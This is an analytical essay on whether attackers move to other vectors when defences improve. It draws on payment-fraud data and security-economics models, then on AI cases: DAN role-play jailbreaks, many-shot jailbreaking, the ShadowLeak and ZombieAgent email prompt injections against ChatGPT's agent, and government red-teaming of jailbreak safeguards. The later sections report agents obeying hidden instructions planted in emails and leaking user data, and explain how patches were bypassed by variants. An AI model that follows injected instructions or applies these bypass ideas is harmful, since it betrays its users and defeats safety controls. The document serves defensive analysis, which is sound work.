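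No learning method can improve much on this rate in general. Barth and colleagues consider an attacker who chooses between two vectors by tossing a coin. Past attacks then don't help predict the next one, but one vector comes up more often by chance, and a plan chosen in hindsight can take advantage of that.

The guarantee holds only if the defender observes every attack, survives all of them and can move the budget without penalty. It also assumes that more spending always raises the attacker's cost at a constant rate, so no vector ever closes completely. Barth and colleagues accept that patches work differently, since a patch does nothing until it is finished and may then stop the attack outright. They had in mind a manager dividing staff among broad areas. For an AI developer, the result therefore supports moving red-teamers and engineers between attack families more strongly than it supports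 waiting to block individual prompts.

The assumptions about the attacker, on the other hand, are pessimistic, since the attacker knows exactly how the defender has divided the budget and need not behave rationally. Against real attackers, who know less, reacting can even beat a calculated plan. If a company finds five equally serious flaws in its software, a proactive defender would divide the work equally, but a reactive one can concentrate on the flaw that attackers have found. Likewise, a proactive defender who has misjudged what attackers want may protect the wrong things indefinitely, while a reactive one will discover the mistake by watching what they attack.

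Later work requires less detail about each attack. In *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) allow the number of attackers, their aims and the number of targets each one attacks to change every round. Even if the defender sees only the combined result, total regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, which they prove is the best possible rate. An earlier method for games with limited feedback had regret growing with the two-thirds power. Ignoring constants, that means a regret of 10,000 rather than 1,000 after a million rounds. However, their defender knows every target in advance and its value to each type of attacker, which an AI developer tends not to know.

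A language model's defence can also adapt during a single attack. *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (2025) tested a defence that keeps updating while an attacker refines a prompt. Throughout the attack, the model's answers stayed closer to refusals than to harmful responses, whereas under a fixed defence its refusals gradually weakened. A defence that can learn from failed attempts can improve before an attack succeeds.

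### Finding flaws first or repairing them faster

A defender who does some of both has to divide the money between finding flaws before attackers do and repairing them afterwards. Majumdar and Chavan model this as a race to find a single vulnerability. The defender finds it at a rate *m*, so the average wait is 1/*m*. An attacker who puts in effort *a* finds it at a rate *ra*, where *r* measures how productive the search is. If the attacker finds it first, the exploit works until the defender repairs the vulnerability, which takes 1/μ on average.

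The attacker gains *v* for each unit of time the exploit works and pays *c* for each unit of effort. The expected profit is

(*v*/μ) × *ra*/(*ra* + *m*) − *ca*.

When the effort is very small, the chance of winning the race is about *ra*/*m*, so each unit of effort brings in about *vr*/(*m*μ) and costs *c*. Further effort is worth less because the chance of winning rises more and more slowly. If even the first bit of effort does not pay, the attacker stays away, and this happens when

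*m*μ ≥ *vr*/*c*.

Since the two rates multiply, doubling the speed of repair deters attackers as much as doubling the speed of discovery. A defender can therefore make up for slow discovery with fast repair, as long as the attacker's gain depends on how long the exploit lasts.

In Majumdar and Chavan's main numerical example, *v* is 4 and both *r* and *c* are 1, so the product has to reach 4. Both of the defender's rates start at 1, and the defender loses 8 for each unit of time the exploit works. Suppose raising the discovery rate by one costs 1.5 and raising the repair rate by one costs 2. The defender then has these main options:

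| | Spend nothing | Cheapest overall | Deter the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery rate | 1 | 1.09 | 2.31 |
| Repair rate | 1 | 1.63 | 1.73 |
| Chance that the attacker gets in | 50% | 33% | 0% |
| Spending | 0 | 1.40 | 3.43 |
| Expected loss | 4 | 1.63 | 0 |
| **Total cost** | **4** | **3.03** | **3.43** |

Full deterrence is affordable and better than doing nothing, but the middle option is better still, because going from there to full deterrence costs another 2.03 and prevents only 1.63 in expected losses. A rational defender therefore accepts a one-in-three chance of an attack.

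Most of the extra money in the middle option goes to repair. As long as the defender is funding both discovery and repair and the attacker is still active, cheaper repair does not change the chance of a successful attack. The defender buys faster repair and less discovery, and the exploit works for a shorter time. A developer that patches more quickly could therefore have as many break-ins as before, even though each one does less damage.

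Whether a defender stops short of full deterrence depends on how much it loses. At the same prices, a defender who lost 12 per unit of time instead of 8 would pay for full deterrence. If the developer loses 8 and other people lose another 4, the developer will tolerate attacks that the group as a whole would pay to prevent.

The model also assumes that harm builds up for as long as the exploit works. This is reasonable for an attacker who uses a jailbroken chatbot to write scam messages every day, since each day without access reduces the takings, but it poorly describes someone who needs one set of dangerous instructions. If the attacker gains a fixed amount *G* as soon as the exploit works, the condition for deterrence becomes *m* ≥ *Gr*/*c*, which does not depend on the repair rate. With *G* = 4 and the other values unchanged, the defender would have to find flaws at four times the original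 rate, however quickly it repaired them.

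## Do attackers move to whatever is left open?

In Böhme and Moore's model, the attacker moves to the next profitable vector as soon as the defender closes the last one. A single repair achieves little if real attackers do the same, but it can achieve a lot if only some of them move. For example, if hardening one vector prevents £100 of harm there and £40 of that harm moves elsewhere, total harm still falls by £60. Payment card fraud is a good place to look for displacement because the British payments industry has published its losses by type of fraud for more than twenty years.

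### Chip and PIN

British shoppers used to sign for card purchases, and criminals could copy a card's magnetic strip fairly easily. Chip and PIN, which banks introduced between 2003 and 2006, replaced the signature with a four-digit code and added a chip that is much harder to forge. According to Böhme and Moore, face-to-face fraud fell from £219 million in 2004 to £72 million in 2006. Over the same period, card-not-present fraud, which covers purchases online, by phone and by post, rose from £150 million to £216 million.

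The first category fell by £147 million and card-not-present fraud rose by £66 million, so at most 45% of the fall reappeared as card-not-present fraud. The true share could be much lower, because card-not-present fraud was already growing quickly. The yearly totals come from APACS, the UK payments association at the time, as reported in Pinsent Masons' *Card fraud in 2004 cost 504 million in UK* (2005), Pinsent Masons' *Chip and PIN hits credit card fraud says APACS* (2006) and American Banker's *For online merchants fraud prevention can be a balancing act*. The last total is slightly below Böhme and Moore's figure.

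| Year | Card-not-present fraud | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | £122.1m | |
| 2004 | £150.8m | 24% |
| 2005 | £183.2m | 21% |
| 2006 | £212.6m | 16% |

If the losses had kept growing at the 2004 rate, they would have reached about £230 million in 2006, more than the actual total. By that comparison, Chip and PIN may not have diverted any fraudsters to the internet.

That probably goes too far. The rollout had begun by 2004, so some of that year's growth may have been displacement. Retailers were also checking more addresses and security codes, which APACS credited with part of the slowdown. Those checks may have kept an influx of criminals from showing up in the totals.

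The other obvious cause is that people were buying far more online. According to The Global Treasurer's *2008 Fraud Figures Highlight Chip and PIN Impact*, card-not-present losses rose by 243% between 2001 and 2008, while the value of online shopping rose by 524%. Losses per pound spent online therefore fell by 45%, though this is approximate because the losses also include phone and postal orders. In *EMV*, named after the technical standard for chip cards, Anderson and Murdoch (2014) write that criminals first reacted by taking their business online. Some surely did, but we can't tell how many from these totals.

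The evidence that fraud moved abroad is stronger. Banks left the magnetic strip on the new cards because many machines in other countries could not read chips, and criminals used copied strips there. ITPro's *Card fraud abroad up claims APACS* (2008) reports that total card fraud rose by 25% in 2007 to £535.2 million, above the 2004 level of £504 million, and that 39% of it took place abroad. The total had fallen in each of the two previous years, so an assessment of Chip and PIN at the end of 2006 would have missed the rise.

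Chip and PIN itself created some new opportunities for fraud. Before the rollout, customers typed their PINs only at cash machines, so a criminal who tampered with a shop's card terminal did not learn enough to withdraw cash. Once shops asked for PINs too, a compromised terminal could supply everything a criminal needed. Anderson and Murdoch report that counterfeit fraud went up after the rollout and took five years to return to its previous level. The rollout also put an unusual number of new cards in the post, and Pinsent Masons reports that losses from cards stolen on the way to their owners rose by 62% in 2004, to £72.9 million. These losses differ from displacement because the rollout itself created the openings that criminals used.

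### Where card fraud went

Chip and PIN did close the routes it was designed to close. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, puts counterfeit card fraud at £4.7 million in 2025, down from £129.7 million in 2004. Face-to-face fraud in British shops was £86.3 million, not much above its 2006 level despite nearly two decades of inflation and growth in card use. Card-not-present fraud was £423.5 million, or 71% of all card fraud.

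Banks have since also made online purchases more secure, for instance by sending customers a one-time passcode to confirm a payment. Criminals responded by tricking customers into handing over the passcodes. Between 2016 and 2025, card-not-present cases more than doubled, from 1.4 million to 3.2 million, but the average loss per case fell from £300 to £132, and total losses fell slightly. UK Finance partly credits the extra checks. Attackers who keep targeting a weak point after it is repaired, or who move to a worse option, may have to do more work for the same money.

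The fastest growth is now in authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal persuades the account holder to send the money. The criminal needs no stolen card or password, so a perfect identity check would not stop it. Losses rose by 19% in 2025 to £576.4 million, while losses from fraud without the account holder's permission fell by 5% to £703.4 million. For the first half of 2026, Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports a 22% rise in authorised fraud, to £316 million, and a 2% fall in unauthorised fraud, to £343.5 million.

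Authorised fraud grew by about £57 million in that half-year, while unauthorised fraud fell by only £7 million. Even if criminals had shifted that entire £7 million to authorised fraud, displacement would leave some £50 million of the increase unexplained.

A similar shift occurred within authorised fraud. In some scams, the victim means to pay a real solicitor or supplier, but a criminal redirects the money. Banks can often catch these by checking whether the name on the receiving account matches the intended payee. In others, the victim pays for an investment or product that doesn't exist, and the check is of little use because the criminal's account is the one the victim meant to pay. UK Finance's figures imply that the first group fell by about £21 million in 2025, while the second rose by about £113 million.

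Some of the losses recorded in 2025 must come from scams that started before the latest defences, because banks record an investment or romance scam when somebody confirms it, which can be years after it began. UK Finance also has an interest in how people interpret the losses, since it wants technology and telecoms companies to pay more towards preventing fraud that starts on their services.

### Spam, hijackings and burglary

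Attackers move most easily when the next method of attack is nearly the same as the last. One phishing gang moved the web addresses for its fake banking sites from one domain registry to another. In November 2008, internet providers cut off McColo, an American hosting company that spammers relied on heavily. Spam dropped sharply, but it came back once the spammers had found other hosts. In both cases the criminals could keep running the same business with a different supplier.

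The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found in 1993 that after airports installed metal detectors, terrorists hijacked fewer planes but took hostages in other ways more often. The detectors made hijacking harder without changing what the groups wanted. A defender who counted only hijackings would have overestimated the benefit.

The evidence from ordinary crime is more encouraging. In 2009 the criminologists Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder to commit, and found that displacement was partial. A burglar stopped by a good lock may try another house or may give up.

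Evaluators can find displaced crime only in the places and categories they examine, so a review of this kind could miss some of it, as the delayed rise in foreign card fraud illustrates. The review is still good evidence that attackers don't always move. How far it applies to AI depends on the attacker. An opportunist who asks a chatbot for help with a scam is more like the burglar than a state hacking team is.

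### Why so many open vectors go unused

Most internet users have some bad habit that a criminal could exploit, such as choosing security questions with guessable answers. Most still get through each year unharmed, although nearly all would be victims by now if people were only as safe as their worst habit. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) attributes this to the economics of attacking many users at once. Its argument is the main objection to treating every open vector as a threat.

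A criminal who attacks a great many people has to make a profit on the whole campaign. If the campaign costs *c* per person, succeeds against a fraction *p* of them and brings in *g* each time it succeeds, the profit from *N* people is

*N*(*pg* − *c*),

which is positive only when *pg* is greater than *c*.

Florêncio and Herley give the example of using a dog's name to get into its owner's bank account. This may occasionally work, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than they are worth. Suppose each name costs £1 to find, and one in a thousand opens an account that yields £500. The criminal would spend £1 million to steal £500,000. Robbing just the thousand people with vulnerable accounts would be very profitable, but the criminal does not know who they are, and finding them is too expensive because most people have better habits.

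This is why Florêncio and Herley say that a mass attacker faces the sum of everyone's effort, whereas an attacker who picks one victim faces that person's weakest point. Suppose the names cost only 30p each, so that the campaign makes a profit of £200,000. If half of the thousand vulnerable people then choose a better security question, the takings halve to £250,000 while the costs stay at £300,000. The campaign now loses money, so the criminal gives up, and the other five hundred people are safe even though they kept their old questions.

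If that is right, attackers move to an open vector only when it is profitable, and many vectors never will be. Defenders who harden every vector would spend a good deal of money preventing attacks that nobody was going to carry out.

However, this argument depends on costs that AI may reduce. If a model could find the dogs' names for 5p each, the original campaign would cost £50,000 and bring in £500,000. Cheaper personalisation would bring some of those unused vectors into use. BioCatch, a fraud-detection company that co-wrote a foreword to UK Finance's report, says criminals already use AI to personalise and automate their attacks, though it sells protection against them and so has reason to emphasise the danger.

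Mass fraudsters who use a chatbot fit Florêncio and Herley's account in one respect. They need a steady supply of messages, and every refusal, delay or closed account raises the cost of reaching each person. If a campaign brings in 50p per person and costs 45p, an extra 10p makes it a loss. A developer can therefore put some fraudsters out of business without making misuse impossible, provided their other options also cost more than 50p per person.

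The comparison is also imperfect because the million bank customers have different habits, while everyone who uses the same hosted model faces much the same safeguards. Criminals who find a jailbreak can reuse it, so the effort of finding it is negligible per message once they have sent thousands. They have to keep finding new jailbreaks only if the developer keeps closing the ones they find.

A determined expert who wants one set of dangerous biological instructions does not fit this pattern. This attacker needs to succeed only once, may value that success very highly, and can spend weeks on a single system. It doesn't matter whether the method would be profitable against a million targets. The expert can work through the earlier chatbot's five vectors, starting with the quickest. The developer should expect the expert to move on from each blocked vector until the remaining ones would take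 more time than the expert is willing to spend.

Prompt injection can be a mass attack or a targeted one. Someone who plants instructions on a public web page, hoping that some visiting agents will obey them, depends on how vulnerable those agents are on average, whereas someone who writes an email for one executive's AI assistant only has to exploit that assistant's weakest point.

### From one AI model to another

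Red-teamers routinely move between attack vectors because that is their job, so their behavior is poor evidence of what malicious users do. But their tests show that an attacker who is blocked in one place often has another option. Grok 4.5 resisted the old biology jailbreaks but was no safer in the other four domains. Attackers can also switch to another company's model. Timm and colleagues' toolkit worked on Grok 4.5 for about $58 and on Gemini 3.1 Pro for about $278, but failed on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

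If a misuser would be equally happy with any of these four models, the cost that matters is the lowest, Grok's $58. If Grok's developer, xAI, made its model as hard to jailbreak as Claude, the lowest cost would rise to only $278, and the misuser would switch to Google's model. If Anthropic or OpenAI doubled its own protection instead, the lowest cost would still be $58. Varian's weakest-link rule applies here to an industry in which each company controls the protection of its own model.

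But some models are more useful to misusers than others, so the $58 understates the value of one company's hardening. Suppose a criminal values a strong model's help at $20,000 and a weaker model's at $5,000, and that jailbreaking them costs $14,000 and $300 respectively. The criminal gains $6,000 from the strong model and $4,700 from the weaker one, so the criminal jailbreaks the strong one. If its developer raises the cost of jailbreaking it to $16,000, the gain falls to $4,000 and the criminal switches to the weaker model. Displacement is complete in this example, but the criminal gets help worth $5,000 instead of $20,000. How much protection a model needs therefore depends partly on how much better it is than the alternatives.

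Open-weight models limit what safeguards on hosted models can achieve, since downloaded copies stay in use whatever their developers do later. If an open model can already do what a misuser wants, better safeguards will mostly lead the misuser to switch to it. If none can, those safeguards still prevent some misuse. The same open model may be good enough for writing scam messages but useless for a difficult cyberattack, so the benefit of safeguards depends on the harm, and it can shrink when someone releases a more capable open model.

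It is harder to get evidence that people who misuse AI switch methods than evidence that card fraudsters do. APACS could add up the losses of all its members and notice when one category fell as another rose, but an AI developer sees only its own users. When somebody stops asking Claude for help with malware, Anthropic's records look much the same whether that person has given up, gone to another company's model or gone back to writing malware by hand. To tell these apart, developers would have to compare records across companies. British banks already do something like this. UK Finance's members shared more than 929,000 intelligence records in 2025.

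Without such data, a fall in misuse on one model is an upper limit on how much misuse its safeguards have prevented. The crime-prevention evidence suggests that some of that misuse stopped rather than moved elsewhere, but it would be unwise to assume so for the few users who could do the most damage, since they probably have the strongest reasons to keep looking for another way.

### A minimum for everyone

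A company that hardens its own model can make its competitors' problem worse, and under the weakest-link rule it has little reason to make its model much more secure than the weakest competitor's. One remedy is to require a minimum level of security from every defender. *Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance* (Hastings and Sethumadhavan, 2025) tested this in a simulation of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment.

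The simulation began with 5,000 companies and 50 gangs, and based the ransoms, recovery costs and security levels on industry data. An average company had a 28% chance of stopping an attack. In each round, a company could spend money on security, buy insurance or do neither, and always chose the option that minimised its expected loss. Security wore off unless the company kept paying for it. Each gang then picked 100 companies at random and attacked those that looked profitable, if it could afford to.

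Left to themselves, the companies lost everything in all 100 runs. Most did nothing at first, which was rational for each one alone, and average security soon fell almost to zero. The gangs collected about $17 trillion in ransoms and spent about $300 billion on attacks.

A rule that every company spend at least 1% of its resources on security in each round did not save the companies. They now spent most of their money on security instead of ransoms, but security improved slowly, and the gangs survived by attacking small, poorly protected companies. When the minimum was 2%, the average company could stop more than 70% of attacks within about ten rounds. The attacks died out because the gangs had not yet become rich enough for targets that were so expensive to attack. The companies spent less on security in total than under the 1% rule because the contest ended much sooner. Higher minimums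 also stopped the attacks but wasted money, and compulsory insurance made hardly any difference.

In the simulation, one company's safety came to depend on another's, although no rule required it, because the gangs used money from weak companies to pay for attacks on strong ones. Displacement usually means that a strong defender sends attackers to a weak one, but these attackers returned to the strong companies with more money.

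The 2% figure should not be taken literally. The companies in the main simulation have no income, so spending 2% per round for 50 rounds would alone reduce a company to about 36% of its original wealth. The simulation stops after 50 rounds without an attack, but if the rule had stayed in force indefinitely, security spending would eventually have used up the rest. When Hastings and Sethumadhavan let wealth grow by 1% or more per round, the companies outgrew their losses even though their security fell to zero. They decline to draw strong conclusions from that version and do not present the model as a realistic picture of the economy.

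The way weak defenders finance attacks on everyone else might carry over to AI. A fraudster who earns money with a poorly protected model can spend some of it on getting into a better one, so a minimum standard would also protect companies that already exceed it. An expert seeking a single set of instructions earns nothing along the way, so a minimum standard would hinder that person only by making the easiest model harder to misuse.

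A minimum requirement for AI developers would also work better if it specified a result rather than a budget. In the simulation, any security spending makes a company better protected, with diminishing returns. But an AI developer could spend 2% of its budget on the wrong vectors and leave a $58 jailbreak open. For open-weight models, the requirement would have to apply before release.

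## What happened when developers patched known jailbreaks and prompt injections?

After a developer blocks a jailbreak, attackers' nearest alternative is often a slightly different version of it, so they don't have to move to another company or another kind of crime. How soon that version appears depends largely on whether the developer blocked a single exploit or repaired the flaw behind it.

### Role-play prompts, 2022–23

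The first jailbreaks to spread widely asked ChatGPT to play a character who had no rules. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared on Reddit, Discord and websites between December 2022 and December 2023. They sorted them by wording into 131 groups. About 90% of these had fewer than nine prompts and circulated for an average of 42 days, while the 11 larger groups lasted 208 days on average. People first posted the original prompt about a character called DAN ("do anything now") on 8 January 2023 and were still sharing close copies on 11 October.

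A prompt can stay online long after it stops working, so Shen and colleagues also tested 55 prompts from the larger groups on three versions of GPT-3.5, the model then used in the free version of ChatGPT. They asked 390 forbidden questions and counted how often the model answered.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Average jailbreak | Best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
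| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The rate without a jailbreak is high because the forbidden subjects included political lobbying and legal advice, which the model often gave freely.

The June update made almost no difference, even though DAN had been public for five months. The November update stopped most of the prompts. The blocked prompts from January had therefore worked on the newest version of the model for between five and ten months.

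OpenAI did not announce what it had changed. The November version refused even to add 1 and 1 when the request followed one of the blocked prompts, so Shen and colleagues suspect a new safeguard that reacted to the jailbreak prompts themselves. The first column of the table fits this explanation, since the model refused forbidden questions no more often than before when they were asked without a jailbreak prompt.

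OpenAI may have blocked the known jailbreak prompts without fixing the underlying flaw, and the patch did not stop people who edited those prompts. When Shen and colleagues changed a tenth of the words, the best success rate rose from 47.7% to 85.7%. They usually needed fewer than ten tries to find a wording that worked better than the original.

The patch still helped. Reworded prompts succeeded 27% to 39% of the time on average, depending on the method, well below the 67% in June. The patch also stopped people who only copied and pasted prompts. There were probably many of them, since 79% of the accounts that shared jailbreaks did so only once. It did less to stop the committed minority, such as one Discord user who refined and shared 36 jailbreaks over 250 days and quickly adapted them to newer models.

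### Many-shot jailbreaking, 2024

Models can pick up a pattern from examples in a prompt without further training, an ability called in-context learning. In 2024 Anthropic described many-shot jailbreaking, a family of attacks that exploits this ability in very long prompts. The attack grows stronger with the number of examples, or shots, following the same kind of mathematical rule as harmless in-context learning. Developers want to keep harmless in-context learning, so the flaw is hard to remove.

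The rule is a power law. Suppose *R* measures how strongly a model resists giving a harmful answer and *n* is the number of examples in the prompt. Then

*R* = *C* / *n*^α,

where *C* is the resistance after one example and α determines how fast the resistance falls as the attacker adds more. On a graph with logarithmic scales, this is a straight line whose height depends on *C* and whose slope depends on α. If the attack works once *R* has fallen to 1, the attacker needs *C*^(1/α) examples.

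Safety fine-tuning could raise the line or flatten it, and some made-up numbers show why the difference is important.

| | *C* | α | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8 | 0.5 | 64 |
| Training raises the line | 16 | 0.5 | 256 |
| Training flattens the line | 8 | 0.25 | 4,096 |

Training can defend against a jailbreak that fills the prompt with examples by making the attack need more examples or by making each added example less effective. If a prompt has room for 100 examples, either kind of training blocks the attack. If the company's next model accepts prompts with room for 1,000, only the second kind still blocks it.

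Rylan Schaeffer, one of the researchers on Anthropic's experiments, writes that fine-tuning increased the number of shots (example dialogues in the prompt) an attacker needed but kept the same scaling law. The training therefore only delayed successful attacks, and developers shortened that delay whenever they let users write longer prompts, which have room for more shots.

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reports a more hopeful result. Fine-tuning a model on many-shot attacks paired with suitable refusals made the attack's effectiveness grow much more slowly as examples were added to the prompt. Unless that growth is eliminated entirely, the attack will still succeed with enough examples. But if it needs more examples than the longest permitted prompt can hold, this family of attacks is blocked until the developer raises the limit.

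Anthropic had more success altering the prompt before the model answered it, which in one case reduced the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. The model itself was as easy to mislead as before, so the protection depended on catching the attack before it reached the model. Even a 2% success rate may be too high if an attacker can try many times.

### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent, 2025

Prompt injection offers a clearer example of a variant bypassing a patch. Researchers at the security company Radware found that an attacker could steal data from a ChatGPT user's Gmail account by sending a single email with hidden instructions. ChatGPT's Deep Research agent obeyed the instructions when it read the inbox, without the user clicking on anything. According to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025), Radware reported the attack to OpenAI on 18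 June 2025 and OpenAI patched it in early August.

Creative Collaboration's *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* (2026) explains that OpenAI's patch stopped ShadowLeak by allowing ChatGPT to open web addresses only exactly as it received them. The agent could no longer send out a user's data by adding it to an address.

Radware (2026) announced a second attack, ZombieAgent, on 8 January 2026, which leaked data through links that complied with the new rule. OpenAI had already patched it in December 2025, according to OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), so Radware must have had a working variant within five months of the first fix. eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets* reports that Radware could also get ChatGPT to save an attacker's rules in its long-term memory, after which the theft continued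 in later conversations without another email.

Both attacks needed an agent that treats a stranger's instructions as if they came from its user, and a way to send data out. OpenAI's first patch blocked one way of sending data out but left the agent just as likely to follow a stranger's instructions. Under the second patch, ChatGPT generally refuses to open links from emails unless the links are already publicly known, according to Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*. This rule should stop more exploits than the first patch because it applies to unknown links however the attacker has prepared them. It doesn't stop attacks that make the agent misbehave without opening a link.

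Five months is only a rough guide to how long such a patch lasts. Radware's researchers knew the original attack better than anyone and had a commercial reason to look for a way around the patch. Criminals might have taken longer to find the variant, or found it sooner and kept it secret.

### Hardening a browser agent, 2025–26

OpenAI has tried to find variants of known attacks before attackers do. Its Atlas browser includes an agent that reads web pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf. Fortune (2025) reported that by 23 October 2025 several people had already posted successful prompt injections against it. OpenAI said it had built systems to detect and block attack campaigns quickly.

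OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes a language model that the company trained to attack the Atlas agent. The attacking model tries an injection on a simulated copy of the agent, reads the agent's reasoning, revises the injection and tries again. Outside attackers can't see this reasoning, so they learn less from each failed attempt than OpenAI's model does.

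It found a new class of prompt injection, including strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports. In one demonstration, the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but a planted email caused the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against these attacks, strengthened the safeguards around it and released the update to all users.

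This repair was more likely than the ShadowLeak patch to cover a whole family of attacks, because OpenAI could generate many examples of the attack and train against them. But OpenAI did not publish attack success rates before and after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much of the family it covered. The company expects to keep working on prompt injection for years and considers it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

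Later figures show progress from one model to the next, though not the effect of any one patch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in which the security company Gray Swan used 1,810 prompt injections from its attack competitions. With 15 attempts at each scenario, attackers succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of cases against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

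OpenAI's own automated tests showed a much larger improvement, with the share of successful injections falling from 3.77% to 0.21%. The two tests count success differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable. OpenAI also trains its models against the kind of automated attackers it uses in these tests, which may explain some of the gap. A weakness of the Gray Swan result is that the attacks came from competitions held months before Astra's release, so nobody had adapted them to Astra.

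### Testing with government institutes, 2025

In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published accounts of tests by the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The accounts cover a wider range of fixes than the public cases.

According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), testers attacked several versions of the safeguard classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic patched some prompt injection weaknesses they found. After the testers got harmful requests past the classifiers by encoding them, Anthropic improved its detection to recognise disguised content whatever the encoding.

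The testers also developed a universal jailbreak that hid harmful exchanges from Anthropic's standard detection methods. Anthropic responded by restructuring its safeguard architecture rather than patching only that exploit. Of the repairs in this record, this was the most explicit attempt to fix a whole class of vulnerability, but Anthropic does not report whether the testers later got past the new design. One of the testers' automated systems had also recently turned a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one, which Anthropic was still using to improve its safeguards.

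OpenAI made the quickest repair, fixing security flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day. Its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found the two flaws in July 2025. The testers at first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. But when they combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent, the combination worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

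A defender who ranked those two flaws by how hard each was to exploit alone would have put them near the bottom of the list. The repair was probably quick partly because these were ordinary software flaws, which engineers can correct directly. It also helped that a developer can stop a multi-step attack by blocking any one step.

Jailbreaks took longer to patch. The UK institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the release of GPT-5 in August. The two met about once a week, and the institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to train its classifiers further. Others revealed product settings that let harmful inputs or outputs through without triggering the moderation system, and OpenAI changed those settings.

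By the end, the institute needed sophisticated techniques to develop a universal jailbreak and set off many moderation warnings in the process. OpenAI had turned off account bans for the testers, but an ordinary attacker who set off as many warnings would probably have been banned before finishing. The repairs had therefore increased an attacker's risk of being banned as well as the hours of work required.

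UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies also gave the testers non-public tools and details of the safeguards. Some of the flaws the testers found would have taken outsiders much longer to discover.

### Patches that make no news

Public reports make patching look ineffective partly because researchers have more reason to announce a successful bypass than a failed attempt. Radware announced that it had beaten OpenAI's fix for ShadowLeak. If its researchers had tried for a month and failed, they probably wouldn't have issued a press release, and the patch would look like a success or, more likely, nobody would be discussing it.

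Companies can correct for this by retesting old attacks. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI retried its historical jailbreaks and found no material regressions. On a benchmark that tests whether models can attack real software flaws, none of the cyber jailbreaks already reported to OpenAI led to a qualifying exploit. Systematic variations of established attacks also produced no successful exploits. The result for variations is more informative, because a patch that blocks only the original wording would fail that test.

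OpenAI chose the variations itself, and a jailbreak could yield some useful help without producing a complete exploit. Still, the result suggests that the company had effectively blocked some families of attack, at least for this sort of help. But when it searched for new methods, it found more jailbreaks that obtained help with developing exploits, and it added mitigations for those.

Hall's tests at 0DIN suggest the same, since far fewer known jailbreaks worked on Fable 5 than on Opus 4.7. Very few of those fixes were reported in the news.

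There is also a bias in the other direction, because attackers have good reason to hide jailbreaks that still work. Shen and colleagues found that one group of prompts took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit, apparently because its users had asked one another not to post them publicly. Three of the less popular prompts, which a developer checking only the famous ones would have missed, still succeeded more than 80% of the time on the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5.

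### Has the cheapest attack become more expensive?

The UK AI Security Institute's measurements of expert time come closest to answering this question. The table combines the institute's published comparison of two systems with figures from a talk by Davies, who works there. It also draws on two later reports, The Decoder's coverage of the institute's GPT-5.5 test and the security firm Penligent's summary of what OpenAI disclosed about GPT-5.6.

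| Date | System | Misuse | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | Unnamed | Biological | 10 minutes |
| Six months later | Unnamed | Biological | More than 7 hours |
| Reported December 2025 | Unnamed | Biological | About 5 hours |
| Reported December 2025 | Same model | Other harms | About 10 minutes |
| 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Cyber | 6 hours |
| Up to July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Cyber | Hours, in some cases |

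Jailbreaking the best-defended systems for biological misuse clearly takes more effort than it used to. The UK AI Security Institute attributes this to extra layers of defence, including better safety training and real-time monitoring, and to more work on finding and quickly fixing universal jailbreaks. It also suggests that misuse may be easier to defend against in areas with few legitimate uses, because the developer can block more requests without inconveniencing ordinary users.

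Jailbreaking a model to get help with cyberattacks probably takes longer now too, at least for OpenAI's models. Six hours is much longer than the 10 minutes Davies gave for harms other than biology a few months earlier, but the 10-minute figure was for a different model and may not have included hacking.

The GPT-5.5 case also shows that it can be hard to tell whether a patch worked. The institute's jailbreak succeeded on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify the final result because the version OpenAI deployed had a configuration problem.

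Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The institute still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing up to the launch. It had extensive inside information about the safeguards, so the hours it needed don't indicate how long an ordinary user would take.

Four private red-teaming companies tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, even though they could see which stage of the defences had blocked each attempt. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison may overstate Astra's improvement, because OpenAI builds its fixed jailbreak tests from attacks on earlier models.

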